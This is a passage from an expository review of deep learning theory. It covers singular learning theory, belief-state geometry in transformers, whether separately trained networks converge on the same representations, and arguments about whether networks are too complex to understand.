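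Measurements inside the network could do more to test these explanations than another fit to the total loss. To test the superposition account, Shi and colleagues propose changing the width or the feature statistics and checking whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss. Testing the quantization model would require researchers to identify a skill, estimate its frequency and prerequisites, and predict the model size at which it will appear before they train a model of that size.

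## Can Bayesian theory explain what forms inside a network?

Bayesian theory can predict the geometry of a small network's activations if researchers know the process that generated its training data. Nobody knows that process for ordinary text. In language models, the theory has mostly given researchers new ways to measure networks and choose training data.

Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each possibility, called the prior, and updates it with data to get the posterior. Singular learning theory applies this to a network's weights to work out which kinds of solution the training data make probable. Computational mechanics applies it to the text a network is reading. Researchers work out what a perfect predictor would believe after each token, then look for those beliefs in the network's activations.

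### Many weights, one function

Classical statistics assumes that changing any parameter in a model changes what the model computes. The loss near the best parameters is then shaped like a bowl, and with enough data the posterior becomes a narrow normal distribution around those parameters.

Neural networks break this assumption. You can double the weights going into a ReLU neuron and halve the ones coming out without changing the output, and if the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming ones can be anything. The loss is then lowest along a curve or surface rather than at a single point. The classical formula for the uncertainty of an estimate divides by the curvature of the loss, which is zero along these directions. The classical penalty for complexity counts every weight, even those that have no effect on the output.

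The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models. It replaces the number of weights with a learning coefficient, λ, which measures how many directions the data constrain. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, define it by volume: the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Suppose ε becomes 100 times smaller:

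- In a direction where the loss rises with the square of the distance, the range of acceptable weights becomes 10 times smaller. Such a direction adds ½ to λ.
- Where the loss rises with the fourth power, the range becomes about 3.2 times smaller, and the direction adds ¼.
- Where the loss doesn't rise at all, the range stays the same, and the direction adds nothing.

If all d weights are of the quadratic kind, λ is d/2, which is the classical answer.

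Volume matters because the posterior probability of a region depends on how well its networks fit the data and on how many of them there are. Because the loss is a negative log probability, a network with average loss L gives n training examples a combined probability of e^(−nL). Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum contribute little, so the volume that counts shrinks like n^(−λ). Multiplying these two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's approximation:

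free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the lowest average loss in the region, λ is the region's learning coefficient and ln is the natural logarithm. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

Suppose solution A has λ = 10, and solution B has λ = 50 but a loss 0.01 lower than A's. B's better fit gives it an advantage of 0.01n, and A's simplicity gives it an advantage of 40 ln n.

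| Training examples | B's gain from fit | A's gain from simplicity | Favored solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 276 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | A |
| About 42,650 | 426 | 426 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | B |

The switch from A to B is abrupt. Because free energy is a logarithm, the approximation favors A by more than 20 billion to one at 40,000 examples and B by about 2 billion to one at 45,000. This could explain why a network might change suddenly from a simple solution to a more accurate one. But n is the number of examples, not training steps, so the formula doesn't predict when a particular training run will make the change.

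### Estimating a learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient is the value of λ for the region around one trained network's weights, w*. Researchers estimate it by moving the weights around at random near w* and recording how much the loss rises. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives this formula:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

The samples come from a distribution proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where β sets how strongly the distribution favors low loss and γ sets how strongly it favors points near w*. In a direction where the loss rises quadratically, the sampled loss exceeds the minimum by 1/(2nβ) on average, however steep the direction is, so the formula gives ½. In a direction where the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance from the minimum, the formula gives ¼.

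For large networks, researchers need a sampler that uses little compute. They usually take ordinary gradient steps on small batches and add random noise to each step. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used 8 chains of 4,000 steps and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each chain. The sampling took about an hour per training run on a TPU, Google's AI chip.

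The shortcut is not guaranteed to be unbiased. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that its estimates agreed with those of a slower standard sampler on a small ReLU network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) compared estimates with exact values in deep linear networks, and warned that estimates can be poor unless the step size is tuned for each network.

Tracking the coefficient during training is a central method of developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's internal structure forms. In small transformers, changes in the coefficient mark stages of learning. Timaeus, an AI safety research organization that works on this theory, reported after 2024 that it had verified key predictions of the theory and applied its techniques to models with billions of parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which relates the coefficient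 to how far a model can be compressed, used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The paper left out late checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable.

### Linking training data to components

A learning coefficient is a single number, and it doesn't identify the data that shaped a component. Susceptibilities do this more directly. The term comes from physics, where it describes, for example, how a material's magnetization responds to a magnetic field. In a network, a susceptibility measures how the average of some quantity φ over the sampled weights would change if one training example z counted slightly more. As Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, explain, this derivative equals a covariance, so nobody has to retrain the network to find it:

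χ(z) = −Cov(φ, loss on z − average loss)

Giving z more weight favors the sampled settings with low loss on z. If φ tends to be high in those settings, its average rises.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference*, measured susceptibilities using quantities tied to individual attention heads in a transformer with 3 million parameters. The susceptibilities separated heads that predict common short phrases from induction heads, which repeat whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. For example, an induction head predicts "Sally" after "Aunt" if "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text.

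In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 interpretable clusters. One contained words that start a sentence, such as "Finally" and "Thus", and another contained opening brackets in multiple-choice questions. The clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Half of the clusters matched a sparse autoencoder feature from Pythia-70M. This agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, because autoencoders trained on networks with random weights also find regularities in text.

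They also derived an explanation for the clusters. The probabilities of each token after each context form a huge matrix that can be split into patterns of decreasing strength. Tokens that follow their contexts because of the same pattern should have similar susceptibilities once the model has learned that pattern. The theory explains why clusters form, but nobody could have used it to list the 510 in advance, because nobody can calculate the patterns for real text.

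Patterning reverses the calculation. Researchers choose a change they want and work out which training examples should count more or less to produce it. *Patterning* (2026) used this method to speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit in a small language model. In a bracket-balancing task, it targeted the learning coefficients of two algorithms to select which one the network learned.

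Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied the method to a reward model, which learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs of them. Such models tend to prefer long or heavily formatted answers. The researchers reweighted the training pairs for a model based on Gemma 2 9B and retrained it. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on pairs where the worse answer was longer or more formatted, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on pairs where the better answer was longer or more formatted. They had intended this trade-off. Overall accuracy hardly changed, averaged over five training runs.

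They also traced an unwanted drop on safety questions to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by ablation. The same weights worked on Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly on Llama 3.1 8B. However, the researchers had chosen the weights using the benchmark that showed the gain, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by 1.4 points. The experiment identifies influential data but doesn't explain the circuit that the data changed.

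### Training is not sampling

The posterior assigns a probability to every weight setting. Training follows one path from one random start, and where it ends depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and the optimizer. A solution can therefore have a high posterior probability even if gradient descent rarely reaches it. *Patterning* acknowledges that its reasoning assumes training finds the solutions the posterior favors.

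One reply is that the local learning coefficient describes the loss around the trained weights, however training reached them. That justifies using it to measure a trained network, but not to predict what training will find. The patterning experiments are a better reply, because weighting the training examples by values calculated from the posterior changed what ordinary training learned in the intended direction. They support the assumption only for those changes. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where researchers could vary the reward instead of the training examples.

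Sampling quality is a separate problem, which *Structural Inference* names as its main limitation. Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined it in Pythia-1B. They used interventions to identify 26 attention heads and MLP layers that help the model close brackets. They then compared this circuit with the loss around all 144 of the model's components at 154 points in training.

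Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Settings strict enough to preserve the predictions produced samples that reflected only the prior. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted the samples to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. In that region the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and in one comparison effects beyond ordinary curvature made up only 0.032% of the estimate. The estimate also never settled on one value, and over part of the range a hundredfold change in the sampling settings multiplied it by about 16.

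At the end of training, the estimates still correlated moderately (0.64) with the components' importance as measured by ablation. The correlation was 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, where the researchers hadn't identified a circuit. During training, changes in a component's curvature also tracked changes in its importance (0.51), but they tracked the typical importance of all components almost equally well (0.50), so much of the correlation comes from a trend across the whole model. A simpler measure, how sensitive the predictions are to a slight rescaling of a component's output, tracked ablation far better (0.98), which is expected because a slight rescaling is close to a small ablation.

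### A fractal predicted in advance

Computational mechanics starts from the data instead of the weights. It treats a sequence as the product of a hidden Markov model, a process with a hidden state that changes at random and affects which token comes next. To predict the next token well, an observer has to track how probable each hidden state is.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. In the version they used, the state stays the same 90% of the time. Each state produces its own main token 85% of the time and each of the others 7.5% of the time. After every token, an ideal observer allows for a possible change of state, multiplies each state's probability by how likely that state was to produce the token, and rescales the results to add up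 to 1:

| Tokens seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and the next token does the same to the copies. The beliefs after all possible sequences therefore form a fractal. Simplex (2025), the research organization where Shai works, stresses that this shape comes from the process of updating beliefs and isn't directly visible in the tokens.

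Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on such sequences and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the predicted beliefs. The fractal appeared in the map's output, emerging gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the points collapsed to the center of the triangle, so the map couldn't produce the fractal from arbitrary activations.

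In another process, different beliefs can imply the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later tokens. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). The network had kept information that was useful only for predicting later tokens. Shai and colleagues found this geometry only when they combined activations from all layers.

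Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, predicted part of the mechanism as well. Belief updating works one token at a time, but an attention layer processes all earlier tokens in parallel. The best it can do is add a separate correction for each:

belief ≈ prior + sum over earlier tokens of (belief given that token alone − prior)

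For Mess3, this implies that attention should shrink by a constant factor with each step back. In one version of the process the factor is 0.55, so a token five steps further back gets about 5% as much attention. Attention in a one-layer transformer followed this pattern. The fractal found after the attention layer also matched the formula's prediction. It differs from the correct fractal, but the MLP layer then turns it into the correct one.

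### Does the network use the fractal?

A linear map can find information that the network doesn't use. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the network from 2024. The original kind of probe reproduced the triangle almost perfectly, but changing the activations along its directions had virtually no effect on the output. One direction in which the activations barely varied held 91.5% of the probe's weight.

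They then penalized large weights in the probe and chose the penalty that made interventions work best. Changing the activations along the new directions mostly shifted the predictions as the theory requires. But this probe's error in reading the beliefs was about 40 times larger, and its triangle was visibly distorted. The network seems to use something like the predicted beliefs, but the near-perfect picture depended on directions the network doesn't use.

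### From one hidden process to language

Text reflects many things at once, such as topic, tone and grammar, and tracking every combination would take far too many dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on a single stream of tokens that combined five hidden processes with three-dimensional states. A joint representation of all combinations needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each process need only 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation.

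A network loses no accuracy by keeping a separate belief about each process when the processes are independent given the tokens. The researchers broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. The networks still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps, and those trained with more noise used more dimensions only later, as training rewarded the extra accuracy. Standard recurrent networks gave partly similar results. If language models also tend to keep beliefs separate, researchers could study one small group of dimensions at a time.

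Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to real language. Gemma 2 2B wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions. A hidden process, with its states arranged in a ring, determined the direction. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on this text alone. A probe recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a network trained on text where the state could jump anywhere.

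That difference is small, but the arrangement of the eight states was more distinctive. Jerpelea first found a ring, but it could have come from the network's memory of neighboring states, so Jerpelea repeated the analysis using only text from before the first change of state. The true order then fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, while in the control networks it fitted no better than a typical order.

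Nobody knows the right hidden states in existing language models. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of features that form a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. In 5 of 13 candidates, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, and none of three control groups passed this test. Only one of the five, apparently related to grammatical person, also had a positive steering score (0.42, compared with 0.36 for the best control). Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

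Researchers can also put a known process in the prompt. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model's predictions came to match it. Its activations formed curves as the mean or spread changed. Steering the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 toward 700 made the predictions too spread out in between, while steering along the curve kept them closer to the intended shape. The model was tracking a distribution, but this is a weaker test of the theory than Mess3 because the researchers measured the curves rather than predicting them exactly.

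### What each theory needs to know

Singular learning theory can predict which of two solutions the posterior favors, but only given the loss and learning coefficient of both. In a language model, researchers usually get those numbers by measuring a network that has already learned the solution. Computational mechanics requires knowing the hidden process that generates the data. A generalized hidden Markov model can represent any distribution over sequences, so the theory covers English in principle, but nobody can write down the model for English.

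| | Singular learning theory | Computational mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before looking inside | Which solution is more probable with a given amount of data | How beliefs are arranged in the activations, and in how many dimensions |
| Left open | What algorithm a solution uses | When the beliefs form during training |
| Clearest test | Selecting one of two bracket algorithms | The Mess3 fractal and attention pattern |
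| Largest models | Measurements at 9 billion parameters, reweighted data at 27 billion | A planted variable at 110 million, a preliminary search at 9 billion |

Researchers have applied singular learning theory to larger models, but mainly to measure networks and adjust their training data. Computational mechanics has yielded more exact predictions about internal structure, though nearly all of them are for small networks trained on artificial sequences. Researchers could test both theories on the same network by training it on text with a planted variable. They would know which beliefs to look for and could check whether the learning coefficient changes when those beliefs appear.

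## Do different networks learn the same things?

Separately trained networks learn some of the same things. Capable models tend to place the same texts or pictures near one another in their internal representations, but they differ in how far apart they place them. Only some of the neurons and attention heads in one network have a counterpart in another.

If a network's contents were an accident of its random starting weights, theorists might still predict its loss or a good learning rate, but not what it represents, and researchers would have to study every new model from scratch. If networks converge, someone who has explained a circuit in one model can look for it in the next. "Zoom In" proposed this kind of universality in 2020 with only anecdotal evidence. Researchers have since tested four versions of the claim, which are easy to confuse:

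| Claim | What two networks would share | What researchers could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Same features | The properties they represent | Labels |
| Same circuits | The steps that turn features into an answer | Explanations of behavior |
| Same geometry | How similar they make any two inputs | Probes, after a translation |
| Same weights up to symmetry | Everything except arbitrary choices, such as the order of the neurons | The whole analysis |

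The claim that networks learn the same weights is the strongest, and it implies the others. Sharing a geometry implies much less. Rotating all of a layer's activations doesn't change the distances between its representations of different inputs, but it makes each neuron respond to a different mixture of features, so two networks can have the same geometry and no neurons in common. Networks can also share features but combine them differently, as in the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition.

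### How a similarity score can mislead

Researchers can't compare two networks number by number, because the fifth neuron in one has no particular relation to the fifth neuron in the other. Instead they run both networks on the same n inputs and compare how the inputs relate to one another. A popular measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), starts with a table for each network, K and L, listing how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. After centering the tables, it calculates

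CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

which is 1 if the tables are proportional. A simpler measure takes each input's k nearest neighbors in one network and counts what share of them are also among its k nearest neighbors in the other.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that CKA can be high for networks that have nothing in common. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. If the activations were pure noise with far more dimensions than there are inputs, every input would be about equally unlike every other in both networks. Both tables would then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they would agree. For d-dimensional noise, CKA comes to about d/(n + d), while the expected neighbor overlap is k/(n − 1) whatever the dimension. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10:

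| Dimensions | CKA of unrelated noise | Neighbor overlap of unrelated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The baseline is lower for real activations than for noise because they are less evenly spread, but it still rises with width. Depth causes a similar problem because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers that could score high by chance, compared with 144 for two 12-layer models. Larger models can therefore look more alike just because they are wider and deeper.

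Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling how inputs are paired between the two networks. They repeat the procedure on the shuffled data, including the choice of the best layers, and find the threshold τ, the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the raw score s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

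### From Plato to Aristotle

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. For their most striking evidence, they gave pictures to vision models and the matching text to language models. The more capable the models were, the more similar their representations appeared. This comparison is a good test because the two models' inputs share only their subject. Two text models could have similar representations simply because both preserve regularities in the same words, as even untrained networks do.

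Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. The models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbors, but not in the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods.

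In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. CKA uses numerical similarities across all inputs, while neighbor overlap is local and ignores those numbers. They built a measure that covers all inputs but ignores distances. For each model, they connected the inputs with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length, and counted how many links the two models' trees shared. This overlap also generally grew with model size, and all 204 combinations scored significantly above chance.

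They then required the lengths of the shared links to agree too, giving each link a weight of

exp(−|ln(length in one model / length in the other)| / τ)

after putting the two models on a common scale. Here τ sets how much disagreement to tolerate. With τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model counts for about 0.39. At that setting the neighbor score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. Any stricter requirement lowers the scores, so the more informative result is that the growth with model size also flattened.

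Although the tree is described as "global", it partly reflects local neighborhoods, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each sample to its nearest neighbor, and these make up at least half of its links. The two scores had a correlation of 0.97 across the 204 combinations. A score significantly above chance can also be far from complete agreement. Still, both studies support the narrower conclusion that capable models agree more on which things are related than on how closely they are related.

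### Translating between models without examples

If two models share a geometry, it should be possible to translate between them without knowing which of their activations correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text embedding models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They embedded a million passages with one model and a different million with another, so no passage had both embeddings.

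Jha and colleagues' system translates each embedding from one model into a shared space and from there into the other model's space. Other networks are trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the system is rewarded for translations they can't detect. Training also requires that an embedding translated there and back roughly match the original, and that similar embeddings stay similar. To test a translation, Jha and colleagues checked whether it was closer to the other model's embedding of the same text than to any of 8,191 others.

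For the 14 directions of translation between models built on different base networks, the method worked on 82% to 100% of texts, while accuracy without translation was zero. Another six directions are not evidence of convergence, because the three models involved all started from the same older model, BERT, so their embeddings already matched almost perfectly without translation.

On medical records, which were unlike the training passages, accuracy fell from 99% to 60% for one pair of models and from 84% to 1% for another. The training is also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Even so, matching thousands of texts correctly would be very unlikely if the two sets of embeddings had unrelated shapes. A translation can stretch and bend the space, so this result is compatible with the finding that distances disagree. The models all process text and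 serve the same purpose, so agreement between them is less surprising than agreement between a vision model and a language model would be.

### Which neurons and features match?

Few individual neurons have a close match in another network. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) directly compared the activations of every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random initializations, using 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons were active on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and some had a recognizable function, such as switching off an attention head.

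Despite the low share, the other neurons may also represent properties found in more than one model. One network might have a single neuron for cars while another uses three for different kinds of car, and none of the four would count as a match. Dictionaries of learned features partly avoid this problem. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) describes work by Lan and colleagues that found significant alignment between features learned from different models.

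*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trains a single dictionary of 32,768 features for four language models and represents each activation with 32 of those features. For matched inputs, any two models shared about 24 of the 32, and the result was the same for a fifth model, OLMo, which was not used to train the dictionary. One feature responded to words for nationalities in all of them. But the method first translates every model's activations into a common space, so it shows that one set of features can describe several models, not that each model would have yielded those features on its own. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) warns that a related kind of joint dictionary overestimates what models share when their activations differ a lot.

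Separate dictionaries can instead make two models look less alike than they are, since even two dictionaries trained on the same model can differ considerably. How much they differ depends on the method. Paulo and Belrose found that older dictionary designs gave more stable features than the newer one they mainly tested, and that frequently active features were more likely to recur.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic. They proved that if every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed dictionary, and all combinations of K features occur in enough variety, then no other equally economical dictionary describes the activations exactly. A smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many features to describe an activation. They give the example of someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree alone,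 that person would need a second word meaning "no sidewalk", so separate words are better.

In experiments on embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 items had matches in all the larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. These results suggest that dictionaries can be a reliable tool for comparing models, but each test used one model at a time, so the experiments did not compare different models.

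### Do the same circuits form?

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained small GPT-style models up to 50 times from different random starts. For each attention head, they searched the same layer of every other copy for the head with the most similar attention pattern. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again toward the last layer.

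Early and late heads were easier to match because they resembled the other heads in their own layer. The middle heads were more distinctive. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more to the model than the stable ones. The residual stream varied much less between copies than the heads did, so different heads may produce a similar overall result. Training with a form of weight decay made the heads considerably more stable, so how universal a circuit looks depends partly on the training settings.

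Other evidence suggests that a model develops in broadly the same way each time it is trained. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token appeared at roughly the same stage of training in every copy of Pythia-14M. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used susceptibilities to compare four copies of a small language model and found very similar large-scale structure, with some unexplained differences.

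*What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of computer code and found circuits for the same concepts in both, but the models processed those concepts in different layers and built up the circuits differently. Comparing only two models can't show whether the differences came from the architecture, the data or the random initialization.

It is also hard to decide when two circuits are the same. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that even within one model, a circuit identified on one version of a task explained all the other versions in fewer than half of the cases tested. Conversely, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and answering science questions, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their task. Finding the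 same heads in two circuits therefore doesn't establish that the circuits carry out the same algorithm.

### The same weights in a different order

Two networks can compute the same function with very different weights. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and computes ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂). Swapping the neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the output. But if you average the weights of the original and swapped networks, the outgoing weights 1 and −1 cancel, so the new network outputs zero for every input.

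To test whether two trained networks are the same up to symmetry, researchers rearrange one without changing its output, then mix its weights with the other's in varying proportions. They measure how far the loss rises above the level expected from the two originals, a rise called the barrier. Reordering neurons was enough to remove the barrier for some simple networks but often not for transformers.

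Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, accounted for more of a transformer's symmetries. For instance, after suitable adjustments, the whole residual stream can be rotated without changing the output, as long as every layer's weights are rotated with it. This let them find paths with a low or zero barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between independently trained vision transformers.

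A low barrier is limited evidence that two networks have learned the same things, because the networks can still differ and one of the methods adjusts the alignment specifically to reduce the loss along the path. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes findings that very wide networks can be averaged without any alignment, because the average behaves like two separate networks whose outputs are combined. The barrier is then low because the networks barely interfere with each other, which gives no reason to think that their weights correspond. Vision models also seem easier to align than language models.

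### One skull, two networks

Networks that behave identically can still differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and outputs its color, so the picture shows everything the network can do. Each neuron's activations across all positions also form a picture.

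The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. Kumar and colleagues made the second by giving the same architecture new random weights and training it by gradient descent to copy the skull.

In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation, because the network computes one regularity in several disconnected pieces and things that should be independent affect one another. They also looked along directions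 other than single neurons, and the disorder remained.

The experiment refutes the idea that equal outputs imply equal features. It is much weaker evidence that two ordinarily trained networks differ, because it compares gradient descent with a human-guided search, and two trained networks might be fractured in similar ways. A network that draws one picture also gains little from reusing anything, while a language model has to handle a vast range of text with a limited number of weights. The evidence for language models is mostly anecdotal. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese.

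### Why might networks converge?

The simplest explanation for similarities between networks is that they learn from similar data with similar objectives. John Wentworth proposes a bolder explanation, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world favors certain summaries, so a wide variety of minds, including human ones, will arrive at roughly the same concepts.

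Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one agent's concept must be recoverable from another's. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. The proof assumes that:

- they agree on how to divide the world into these two parts, and make the same predictions about them;
- each has a hidden variable, or latent, that fully explains the connection between the parts, so that anyone who knows the latent learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁.

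Alice's latent is natural if, in addition, either part alone determines it. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is an approximate example. You can measure it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once you know it, examining the molecules in one portion gives you almost no further information about those in a distant one.

If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, whatever Bob's latent is. This is because both parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, contain the information in Alice's latent, and Bob's latent must capture everything the two parts have in common. Only natural latents have this guarantee, since Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and Alice's would then have to be worked out from that part alone.

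The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The bias explains the correlation between the batches, and the majority side will usually be the same in both. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority side in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

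Natural latents don't always exist. If each batch contains only one coin flip, both flips still depend on the coin's bias, but neither flip is enough to determine it, so no exact natural latent exists. Different language models also make somewhat different predictions, so they meet the assumptions approximately at best.

A larger gap is that the theorem concerns what Bob's latent contains, not how Bob stores or uses it. The function that recovers Alice's concept from it could be extremely complicated. Sutter and colleagues showed that a match means little when any mapping is allowed. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that explain the connection between two parts of the world. This is plausible, but they don't prove that training finds natural latents.

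### Which claim has the best support?

The claim about geometry has the best support, if it means that capable networks represent the same inputs as related. This similarity remained after calibration, holds between images and text, and is consistent with the successful translation of text embeddings. The same tests gave little support to the stronger claim that the distances also match.

Some features clearly recur across networks, but nobody can reliably say what percentage do until dictionaries trained on the same model agree better with one another. The evidence on circuits suggests that networks share concepts and some familiar kinds of attention head but arrange their middle layers differently. The only support for the claim about weights comes from modest-sized networks and from a test that networks with different weights can also pass.

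The best-supported claim, that different networks learn similar relationships between concepts, is one of the less useful ones for interpretability. Two models may both place "spider" near "ant" but process "spider" in different layers and attention heads, so researchers who have explained a circuit in one model have to check whether the explanation holds in the next.

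## Could a network be too complex to understand?

Nobody has proved that a large neural network is beyond human understanding. But the arguments for that view make it unlikely that anyone will write an account of a language model that is both complete and short enough for a person to understand.

### Weather, brains and networks

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, argue that researchers who study neurons and circuits are working at the wrong level. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

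1. A complex system has a huge number of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections between them, and it has properties that a few of the same parts would not have.
2. Scientists make progress on such systems by studying large-scale patterns. Meteorologists don't follow single molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's behavior neuron by neuron.
3. Modern networks are complex systems, and their complexity is what makes them capable.
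4. Researchers should therefore start from a network's large-scale properties and not expect to explain it through its parts.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, hardly changed in a 2020 test when researchers set layers of the network to random values. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind spent months on a single task in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and the components it found did worse when the task's format changed slightly. The two prefer representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons, and want fewer resources devoted to mechanistic interpretability.

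Simon and colleagues agree that researchers should look for large-scale patterns, but they draw a more hopeful conclusion. Statistical mechanics makes precise predictions from summary statistics, without tracking the motion of every particle. At larger scales, most details of a physical system stop mattering and a few aggregate effects remain. A theory of networks could likewise predict the loss or the best learning rate without following individual weights, and existing theory already does this to some extent.

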